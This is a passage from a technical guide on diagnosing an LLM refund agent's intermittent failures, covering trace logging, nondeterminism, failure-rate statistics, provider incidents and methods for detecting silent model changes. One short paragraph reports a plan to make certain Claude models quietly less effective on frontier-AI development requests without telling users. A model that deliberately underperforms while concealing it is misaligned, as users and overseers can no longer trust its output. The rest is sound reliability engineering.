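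Refund tickets contain names, addresses and order details, so a complete log is a privacy risk. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies keep sensitive content in separate storage with its own access controls and put only references to it in the log. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before it writes the log. But removing text changes the agent's context. If the shop deletes the order number, the agent can't look up the order at step 4. Replacing each value with the same substitute everywhere would fix that, but if an unusual character in a customer's name triggered the failure, replacing the name would make the failure disappear.

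Storage is a smaller problem for text. Suppose each of the refund agent's nine steps adds 2,000 tokens to the context. Because every request repeats the history, the nine requests total 90,000 tokens, or about 360 kilobytes at four bytes per token. A week of 400 runs would need 144 megabytes, or about a fifth of that if the recorder stored each piece of text only once. Agents that work from screenshots would need far more space. Chawla and Koul measured a delay of 23 microseconds per recorded call, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

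### Restoring the environment instead

A snapshot saves the state of the environment, such as its files, databases and running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a web browser. It captures the browser's memory as well as the files, and many new runs can start from the same snapshot. Restoring it closes the existing network connections, and the checks afterward can't prove that the restored state is identical to the original. Services outside the saved environment may also have changed since the snapshot was taken.

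A restored environment can respond to calls the original agent never made, which is its main advantage over logged results. If the live agent looks up a different order, that order will be in the restored database but not in a log of the original run. The drawback is that somebody must have taken the snapshot at the right moment, while every run produces a log.

An environment can sometimes be rebuilt from the log. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for coding agents by working out what must have existed at the start. If the agent installed a package halfway through, for instance, the starting environment should not include it. The system then repeats the recorded tool calls in order, compares each result with the original, and corrects the environment where they differ. Even if every result matches, files that the agent never touched may still be wrong.

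It makes sense to combine the two methods for the refund agent. The shop can give the agent the logged results for steps 1 to 4, then run it live from step 5 with a database restored to the time of the ticket. The shop can't take a snapshot of the payment company's systems, so step 7 needs a simulated payment tool. The shop should first test that tool by comparing its responses with those in the logs.

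## Measuring the failure rate and the share due to chance

With recorded inputs and a test copy of its systems, the refund shop can run the agent on the same tickets many times. It can then estimate how often the agent fails and check whether the failures are spread evenly across tickets or concentrated on some of them.

### Why identical requests differ at temperature 0

The same request often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and ends at 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractions, keep more digits but have the same problem,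 so a sum can depend on the order of addition.

A model computes the score of one token by adding up a huge number of products. Providers process requests from many customers together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may split up a long sum differently for different batch sizes. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the refund agent's scores. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which token scores higher.

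Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a large open model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. When the researchers replaced the routines that do the sums with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

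Someone who runs an open model can make that trade, but a customer of a hosted model generally can't. The trade may not help much anyway, since Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that it made none of their three small models reliable.

Setting the temperature to 0 on its own is even less useful. In the software-repair experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the success rate varied from run to run at least as much at temperature 0 as at the normal setting. For one agent, the standard deviation was 0.7 percentage points at the normal setting and 1.2 at temperature 0. The temperature can also change the success rate. A model trained for software repair solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another model scored about the same at both of its settings. An investigator who sets the temperature to 0 to make a failure easier to study may therefore measure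 a different failure rate from the one customers experience.

### How precisely 400 runs measure a rate

The refund agent failed in 48 of 400 runs, which suggests a failure rate of 12%. Another 400 runs under the same conditions would probably give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. If p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of runs, the interval contains every true rate p for which

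|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical size of the sampling error if the true rate is p, and the factor 1.96 makes the interval contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval is 9.2% to 15.6% for 48 failures in 400 runs, and 2.5% to 6.4% for the previous week's 16 failures. If the true rate had been the same in both weeks, a gap this large would occur about 3 times in 100,000. The shop can be confident that something changed, although the change might only be in the mix of tickets.

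The confidence interval for the failure rate is very wide when there are few runs. With one failure in ten runs, it extends from 1.8% to 40%. Halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

Bhardwaj bases his three verdicts on this interval. An agent passes if the whole interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". The interval for the refund agent's success rate in the second week is 84.4% to 90.8%, so if the shop required 85%, the verdict would be inconclusive even with 400 runs.

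These formulas assume that runs are independent and share the same failure rate. Bhardwaj lists ways hosted models can break these assumptions. A provider may store an answer and return it for repeated requests, so that ten runs are one run copied ten times. A provider may also update the model halfway through a test. He recommends randomising the order of runs and finishing the test in less time than the provider usually takes between updates. If the shop is comparing two versions of its agent, it should alternate between them, so that a busy afternoon or an update affects both.

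### How many runs to plan for

If an agent's failure rate is p, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants to observe at least one failure therefore needs the smallest n that brings this chance below 5%.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes many more. Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for the number of runs per version. If the shop accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real rise from p₁ to p₂, it becomes

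n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one failure at a 12% rate | 24 |
| See at least one failure at a 4% rate | 74 |
| See at least one failure at a 1% rate | 299 |
| Detect a rise from 4% to 12% | 244 per version |
| Detect a rise from 4% to 5% | about 9,300 per version |

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small change takes a very large number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about published comparisons between agents, many of which report a single run. With the variation typical of their experiments, detecting a two-point improvement four times out of five takes nine runs through all 500 tasks for each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

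### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the answer becomes clear early. But checking the Wilson interval after every run and stopping once it looks convincing raises the real error rate above 5%, because each check is another chance to reach a wrong conclusion.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, lets an engineer check the results after every run. Suppose she has changed the refund agent's instructions and wants to know whether its failure rate is 4% or 12%. She starts with 1. A failure is three times as likely at 12% as at 4%, so after each failure she multiplies the number by 3. A success is slightly less likely at 12% (0.88 against 0.96), so after each success she multiplies it by 0.88/0.96, or about 0.917. She concludes that the rate is 12% if the number reaches 19 and that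 it is 4% if the number falls to 1/19. The limit of 19, which is 0.95/0.05, keeps the risk of each error to about 5%.

Three straight failures end the test, because each one triples the likelihood ratio and 27 is past the stopping threshold. Thirty-four straight successes also end it, and one failure raises the number of successes needed by about 13. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 48 runs on average if the failure rate is 12% and 67 if it is 4%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 115.

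The engineer has to draw the tickets at random. If she works through them in order of arrival, she might get 34 successes only because the morning's tickets were easy. The test can also only support one of two failure rates. If the change brought the rate down to 8%, the test would still stop and could easily support either one.

Bhardwaj tried the sequential test on agents for shopping, customer support and programming. It always stopped after 22 runs, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed test. But every agent succeeded in every run, so the results show how few runs the method needs to pass a reliable agent, not how well it detects a drop in the success rate. He also condensed traces into "fingerprints" that capture such things as token use, and these detected changes in behaviour that the pass rate missed. A change in behaviour need not cause any failures, so the fingerprints are more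 useful for checking whether a provider has changed the model.

### Telling even noise from a hidden trigger

As with the invoice agent, a 12% failure rate doesn't show whether every ticket is equally likely to fail. A fifth of the tickets might fail 44% of the time and the rest 4%, which also averages 12% (0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 4%). Running each ticket ten times can distinguish these two possibilities. The table shows how many of the 400 tickets should fail a given number of times, rounded to whole tickets.

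| Failures in ten runs | Tickets, if all have a 12% risk | Tickets, if a fifth have a 44% risk and the rest 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 213 |
| 1 | 152 | 91 |
| 2 | 93 | 23 |
| 3 | 34 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 38 |

The variance of the failure counts sums up the difference. If every ticket has the same risk p, the variance is 10p(1 − p), which is 1.06 at 12%. If the risk differs between tickets, the variance has two parts:

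10 × (average of p(1 − p)) + 100 × (variance of p)

For the mixture in the last column, this is 10 × 0.08 + 100 × 0.0256 = 0.80 + 2.56 = 3.36. The 0.80 comes from chance within tickets and the 2.56 from differences between them.

When the refund shop runs its 400 tickets ten times each, it gets counts close to those in the last column and a variance of 3.36. If all tickets had the same risk, the variance would exceed about 1.18 only one time in twenty. So some tickets are much riskier than others, because of something about the tickets or about what the agent finds when it works on them.

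Instead of doing four thousand runs, the engineer can rerun each of the shop's 48 failed tickets once. If every ticket carries a 12% risk, about 6 should fail again. Under the mixture, about 35 of the 48 come from the high-risk group, so about 16 should fail again. She was tempted to call one failure a fluke after a single rerun, but rerunning all 48 tickets would help her tell these two cases apart.

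Some tickets may be harder than others, with several items or an unclear complaint, so an uneven spread doesn't prove that one removable condition triggers the failures. The shop can check this by running the first week's tickets in the same way. If their counts were just as spread out around a lower average, difficulty would be a better explanation than something new. An even spread doesn't rule out a trigger either, because the test misses triggers that change between attempts at the same ticket. Identifying a trigger takes experiments on the context and tools.

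### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in individual outcomes that comes from differences between tickets. If μ is the overall failure rate, it equals

ρ = (variance of p) / (μ(1 − μ))

ρ is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same ticket. If every ticket has the same risk, ρ is 0. It is 1 for the invoice agent and 0.0256/0.1056, or about 0.24, for the refund agent. An investigator can estimate ρ from the failure counts alone. With ten runs per ticket, the variance of the counts is 1 + 9ρ times what it would be if every ticket had the same risk. For the refund agent, the variance is 3.36 instead of 1.06, a ratio of about 3.18, so ρ is again about 0.24.

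It is worth looking for a cause even when most of the variance is due to chance. A correlation of 0.24 means that 76% of the variance is chance within tickets, not that 76% of the failures are bad luck. Reducing the risky tickets' failure rate from 44% to 4%, the same as the others, would cut the overall rate from 12% to 4% and remove two thirds of the failures. The share of variance due to chance is still large because a ticket with a 44% risk is unpredictable from run to run.

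The share also depends on which tasks and settings a study includes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate specialist scientific models under 432 configurations, which varied settings such as the time limit and how much information the agent had about the specialist model. Among runs that beat a trivial score, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. A wider range of configurations would probably have lowered this share. In their comparison, giving the agent more information mattered more than giving it more time or a larger model.

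If the shop runs 100 tickets ten times each, results from the same ticket are correlated, so the 1,000 results estimate the overall failure rate only about as precisely as 314 runs on different tickets would (1,000 divided by 3.18). Putting n = 1,000 into the Wilson formula therefore gives an interval that is too narrow. Repeated runs help show which tickets are likely to fail, but running new tickets is a better way to measure the overall rate.

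### What repeated runs of real agents show

Real agents' failures seem to be partly random and partly predictable. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 test points, which paired 16 programming tasks with two simulated customers, one neutral and one rude. Fifteen test points passed the formal checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 had mixed results. The overall quality score barely varied, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.9.

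The counts that Podivilov and colleagues published are enough for the spread test. The agent passed 116 of 160 checks, or 72.5%. If every point had the same chance of passing, only about 6 would have passed all five times, and the variance in passes per point would be about 1.0. The actual variance is about 2.4, which gives an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.36. Podivilov and colleagues describe the instability as concentrated in a small set of points, but half of the points were unstable.

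An agent's failure rate can stay the same from run to run while many individual tasks change outcome, so tracking only the rate misses these changes. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several models twice on the same 278 short tasks, which used web page controls such as sliders and date pickers. One model that worked only from screenshots scored 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome (about 48 tasks, 24 in each direction). If every task had a 52.5% chance of success, about half of them would have changed, so most tasks were fairly predictable for this agent. The figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.65.

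The software-repair runs of Bjarnason and colleagues fit this pattern. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved fewer than 1% of tasks in all five runs and 88% in at least one. It actually solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% in at least one.

To find where such variation comes from, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, compared two runs of the same model at temperature 0. They used 50 web projects, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. The agent has two attempts at each task and skips the rest of the project if both fail. The runs differed only in the feedback the agent received after a failed first attempt. On the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

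Yang and colleagues treat all of this as noise, because the feedback comes after the first attempt. But feedback that helps the agent pass task 3 also gives it a first attempt at task 4, which it would otherwise have skipped, so some of the changes may be effects of the feedback. The skipping rule also inflates the count, because one early failure makes the agent skip every later task in the project. The cleanest evidence comes from projects where the feedback was switched off in both runs. In one of these, first-attempt success still fell from 25% to 0%.

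Based on their logs, they attribute the variation to the tools rather than to the model's sampling. Sometimes the agent contacted a web server before the server had finished starting, a command ran past its 60-second limit, or a directory listing came back in a different order. These are plausible causes, and an investigator should look for them in the refund agent's traces. The logs can't rule out numerical differences in the model, though. In the Django example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the two runs diverged before either had used a tool.

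### Comparing randomness, instructions and planning

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one suspected source of unreliability at a time. They removed randomness, rewrote vague instructions, and tested whether agents fail because they choose a different plan on each run.

For the three smaller models, the agent wrote a plan once and followed it in every run, with the random draw and numerical differences removed. The model that had become less reliable without randomness returned to about where it had started, with the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rising from 16.6% to 21.9%. Another model gained almost nothing from the fixed plan, and the third lost most of what it had gained from removing randomness. A plan written before the agent has tried the task can be bad, and the agent then follows the same bad plan in every run.

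For three stronger models, they extracted plans from earlier successes and failures. They also tested a simulated user that told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt and let it try again, up to five times. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Clearer instructions and two rounds of plans from earlier runs | Original instructions and a user who explains failures |
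|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 42.4% | 63.4% |

Part of the benefit in the last column comes from the extra attempts. When the simulated user said only that an attempt had failed, Kimi 2.5 still reached 49.6%. The simulated user and the plans also relied on information from the checker, which a company handling live requests wouldn't have.

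These experiments show that changes in the context can affect a large part of the unreliability, even while the sampling noise remains. They don't show that instructions matter most and randomness least, because the researchers never compared the two on the same agent. They removed randomness only from the small models and clarified instructions only for the strong ones.

Their method of comparison is also worth copying. They ran the same tasks under both conditions and counted how many became fully reliable and how many stopped being so. With clearer instructions, GPT-5 improved on 48 more tasks than it got worse on. Comparing each task with itself controls for differences in difficulty and shows when a change helps some tasks but harms others. The refund shop could do the same with its 400 tickets.

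### How many clean runs confirm a repair

Suppose the shop believes it has fixed the fault and the next 75 runs all succeed. At a true failure rate of 4%, this would happen slightly less than 5% of the time, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below about 4%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is about 3/n after n runs without a failure. It never reaches zero, but about 300 such runs would lower it to 1%.

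Requiring 75 clean runs can also be too strict. If the repair removes only what went wrong in the second week, the agent returns to its old failure rate of 4%, and 75 runs will contain three failures on average. The shop would then reject a good repair about 95% of the time. The sequential test of 4% against 12% is more suitable for such a repair, while requiring clean runs is right for a failure that ought to disappear completely.

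If the failures are concentrated in certain tickets, testing a repair on those tickets takes fewer runs. On tickets that fail 44% of the time, six successes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time without a repair. On randomly chosen tickets, it takes 24 successes in a row to rule out the old 12% failure rate with similar confidence. The shop still needs some runs on its other tickets, in case the repair has made those worse.

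The more repairs an engineer tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will appear to work. An agent with a 12% failure rate gets through 24 runs without a failure about 4.7% of the time. If she tries ten useless changes and gives each one 24 runs, there is a 38% chance that at least one will have no failures. She should therefore retest the most successful change on new runs before concluding that it works.

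## Checking whether the provider changed something

The model behind the refund agent runs on a provider's machines, which the shop can't inspect. If the provider changed something between the two weeks, the shop may have no evidence of it except the agent's behaviour. The shop can resend old inputs and compare the results. Providers' accounts of past faults show what to look for.

### What can change without notice

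A provider can train a model further, which alters its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also quantize the model, storing the weights with fewer digits so that it costs less to run, or replace it with another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that on January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Together AI announced the switch in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have seen only that the answers had changed under the same model name.

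The provider may also add its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Default settings also matter, because they apply whenever a request omits an option.

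Even if all of that stays the same, the provider may send requests to a different group of servers, install new hardware, or update the compiler that turns the model's code into instructions for a chip. Claude now runs on four families of chips, each with its own software, according to an Anthropic video that the programmer Simon Willison transcribed.

A few changes are deliberate and aimed at particular requests. Anthropic planned to make its Claude Fable and Mythos models less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports that after an outcry, the company said it would make the limit visible. The hidden limit would not have affected a refund agent, but it might have made a research agent fail on some tasks for no reason its owner could see.

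### Why a fault on some servers looks intermittent

Suppose a fault affects a share s of a provider's servers, and each request goes to a server at random. A run that makes n requests reaches at least one faulty server with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The refund agent makes nine requests per run, so a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about 7% of its runs, and a fault in 16% of requests would affect about 79%.

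Some routing systems are "sticky", meaning they keep sending a conversation to the server that handled its first message. In that case, only 0.8% or 16% of runs would reach a faulty server, but the fault could affect every decision in those runs. If 16% of the refund agent's runs landed on faulty servers and failed 54% of the time, while the others failed 4% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 12%. An engineer who reran one of the failed tickets would probably reach a healthy server and get a correct refund.

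A fault like this would spread failures evenly across the tickets, because the choice of server doesn't depend on the ticket. In the shop's repeated runs, some tickets failed much more often than others. This is evidence against a random fault, but the provider could still have a fault that depends on the request, such as one that affects only long contexts.

Faults that make requests fail are easy to spot because they leave an error in the trace. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a notice about an incident on June 16, reports an error rate of around 10% on all Sonnet and Opus models for 37 minutes, and on Opus 4.8 for another 80 minutes. A fault is much harder to notice when the server returns a worse answer that looks normal.

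### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

Anthropic had three faults of the harder kind in August and September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them in unusual detail.

The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for an upcoming version with a context of up to a million tokens. The share grew after Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing on August 29. It reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025). A user's later requests tended to go to the same servers, so someone who had one bad answer was likely to get more. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

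The share also depended on where customers bought access. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An investigator who suspects the provider can therefore run the same inputs through a second platform for comparison, although that platform may have faults of its own.

The second bug began on August 25 with a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

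The third bug could remove the most likely token from the tokens the model could sample. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to a 32-bit format to speed them up, so two operations could identify different tokens as most likely. When that happened, the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Anthropic added a workaround for dropped tokens in December 2024 and removed it in late August 2025, believing that a rewrite had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

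That bug was frustrating to investigate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway.

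Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault may also have been too small to notice. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with one request each, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about four tasks and lower the score by at most 0.8 points. Scores for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied by about that much from run to run.

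Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The reports they did have seemed to contradict each other because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident notice, says that users' reports helped it isolate the bugs. The notice first gave dates for the routing error on September 9, five weeks after the error began. A status page with no incidents is therefore weak evidence that the provider is working normally. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and now runs quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

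### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in March and April to the software around the model. The changes lowered the quality of Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | In effect | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
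| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| A new instruction told the model to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Coding work with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The model and its servers had not changed, so customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API saw no difference. But a company that had built its agent on the Claude Agent SDK, one of the affected products, could have seen its failure rate rise.

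The second change shows how narrow the conditions for a fault can be. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, it deleted the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued without the reasons for its earlier decisions, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

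This bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Engineers had trouble reproducing it, partly because an unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Because the bug occurred only in old sessions, a monitor that sent a new question every hour would never have found it, though an agent that often waits more than an hour for a customer's reply would have triggered it often.

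The third change limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that their staff should use the same product as their customers. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, about complaints over its coding agent, describes moving all internal use to the setup that outside users had. OpenAI also planned extra evaluations across its combinations of server clusters and hardware. The refund shop can likewise run its tests through the account, settings and software version that handle real tickets.

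### Tests that detect a change from outside

A customer can keep sending the same questions and check whether the answers change. The simplest way is to run a small benchmark on a schedule. This works with any model, but detecting a small change takes a lot of questions. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, compares the text of the answers instead of their scores. It collects many answers to the same prompts on two occasions and counts the positions where two answers have different tokens. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different occasions should differ about as much as answers from the same occasion.

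Log-probability tracking needs far less text. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, and some services will return it for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. Chauvin and colleagues compare two periods as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Do this N times in each period.
2. For each token i, average its log probability over the first period (aᵢ) and the second (bᵢ). If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
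3. Average the absolute differences over all m tokens to get the test statistic.
4. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups of N and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this many times.

The statistic in step 3 is

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real S. A small p-value means that a difference this big would rarely arise if nothing had changed.

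Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first period and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the second. Their log probabilities go from −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 to −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, so S is (0.18 + 0 + 0.69)/3, or 0.29. If repeated responses normally vary by only a few hundredths, ten responses per period would show this change clearly. According to the earlier formula for comparing two rates, an investigator who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 270 responses per period to detect the last token's rise from 10% to 20%.

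In tests on altered copies of small open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of extra training. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one of 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three of these changes were to models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

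A February 2026 test by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output text. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0, tiny numerical differences decide which of these tokens the model outputs. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

To find border inputs, the researchers send very short random prompts three times each and keep those whose answers differ. For each endpoint, they choose five such prompts and collect 50 answers to each as a reference. A later check needs only three answers per prompt. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model.

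The costs below are for one year of hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | What the provider must return | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Answers | $332 | Can miss a change that leaves the score alone |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | $146 | Often missed small changes in the tests |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | Most endpoints do not return them |
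| Border inputs | The first token of the output | $2.20 | Some endpoints have no usable prompts |

### False alarms and blind spots

If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a year of hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms for a single endpoint. In their field study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. These limits should remove nearly all false alarms, but they also miss modest changes, such as the shift in the example above, which had an S of 0.29.

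The border-input test has a similar problem because it uses so few answers. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. This would happen on all five prompts at once in only about one check in a thousand. The researchers also required a change to last at least four days, so they would have missed a fault that a provider fixed in two days.

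A detected change may be real but unrelated to the agent's failures. It is stronger evidence if it happened around the time the failures began. The endpoints in the log-probability study averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year, so the chance of one falling in any given fortnight by coincidence is about 3%. If the refund shop had been running such a monitor and it had raised an alarm just as the failures began, the provider would have become a strong suspect.

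Many endpoints don't allow these tests. Only 23% of those that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The later study found border inputs on 78% of its 131 endpoints. Two of the other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, including its first token. The border-input test works best at temperature 0, a setting that recent Claude models ignore or reject.

A fault may also affect too few servers for a monitor to detect. With hourly requests, a fault that affects 0.8% of them would show up about once every five days. Even if it affected 16%, most of the responses in an average would come from healthy servers, so S would exceed 1.0 only if the log probabilities from the faulty servers were off by more than 6 on average, which is a change in probability by a factor of over 400. An investigator who suspects a small group of servers should check the individual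 responses for a second cluster of values.

Log probabilities can also look normal when the fault occurs after the server calculates them. If the server reports them before it selects a token, a bug in the selection, like Anthropic's third one, would leave them unchanged. The monitors also send only a letter or a very short prompt, so they can't reveal a fault that occurs only with a long history or a tool call.

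### Sending the old contexts again

The refund shop has no monitoring data from before the failures, but it has recordings of the first week's runs. It can use them to ask whether the agent does worse today on inputs it used to handle well:

1. The engineer picks 200 of the first week's 400 runs at random.
2. She restores the recorded instructions, ticket and settings for each one. She connects the agent to that week's policy pages and order data, and to the simulated payment tool.
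3. She runs the agent from the first step with the live model, starting a new session each time so that sticky routing doesn't tie the whole test to one server.
4. She grades the results with the first week's checker.

The agent fails in 8 of the 200 runs, which is 4%, the same as before. Both measurements have sampling error, and the typical error in the difference between them is

√(0.04 × 0.96/400 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 0.017

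or 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 2.8, so a rise of more than about 3 points on these inputs is unlikely. If their failure rate had gone up to 12%, the engineer would have seen eight or fewer failures only about 7 times in 100,000.

If the old contexts had failed 12% of the time, she would have had to check the shop's own software before blaming the provider. Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output*, a changelog entry for a library used to build agents, reports that the library left out a temperature setting of 0 without warning, so the models ran at the default, near 1. A company that installed the corrected version would see its agent's behaviour change even though the provider had changed nothing.

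The result doesn't rule out a provider change that affects only other inputs. A model update could make the agent worse at reading a kind of page that appeared only in the second week, and the old contexts wouldn't reveal this because they don't contain that kind of page. The provider may also have had a fault during the second week and fixed it since, as Anthropic did within days for its Opus models. A temporary fault is less likely here, because the second week's tickets still failed about 12% of the time when the shop ran them ten times each.

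The engineer should run the old and new contexts in random order over several days, as when comparing two versions of the agent, so that a load-balancing fault affects both about equally. Any remaining difference must come from the contexts themselves or from a change by the provider that harms only the new ones.

To separate those two explanations, she would have to run the new contexts on the model as it was in the first week. With an open model, she may be able to do this by running the original weights on her own machines. With a hosted model, she can try an earlier dated version if the provider still offers one, but she can't confirm that the servers behind it haven't changed.

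## Ranking suspect steps from recorded runs

The refund shop now suspects something in the second week's contexts, but each run has nine steps and thousands of tokens of context. Testing every part would take too many runs, so the engineer can use the recordings she already has to rank which parts to test first. She can either ask a model to read a failed trace or count how often each event occurs in failed and successful runs to find those that occur mostly in failures.

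### Asking a model to read one trace

The easiest method is to give one failed trace to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. It contains 184 failed traces from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with its decisive error, which is the earliest step at which replacing the action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts chose these labels by reading the logs, without replacing any action and rerunning the system. The work took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

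Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to find the error in a trace: reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy for the exact step was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

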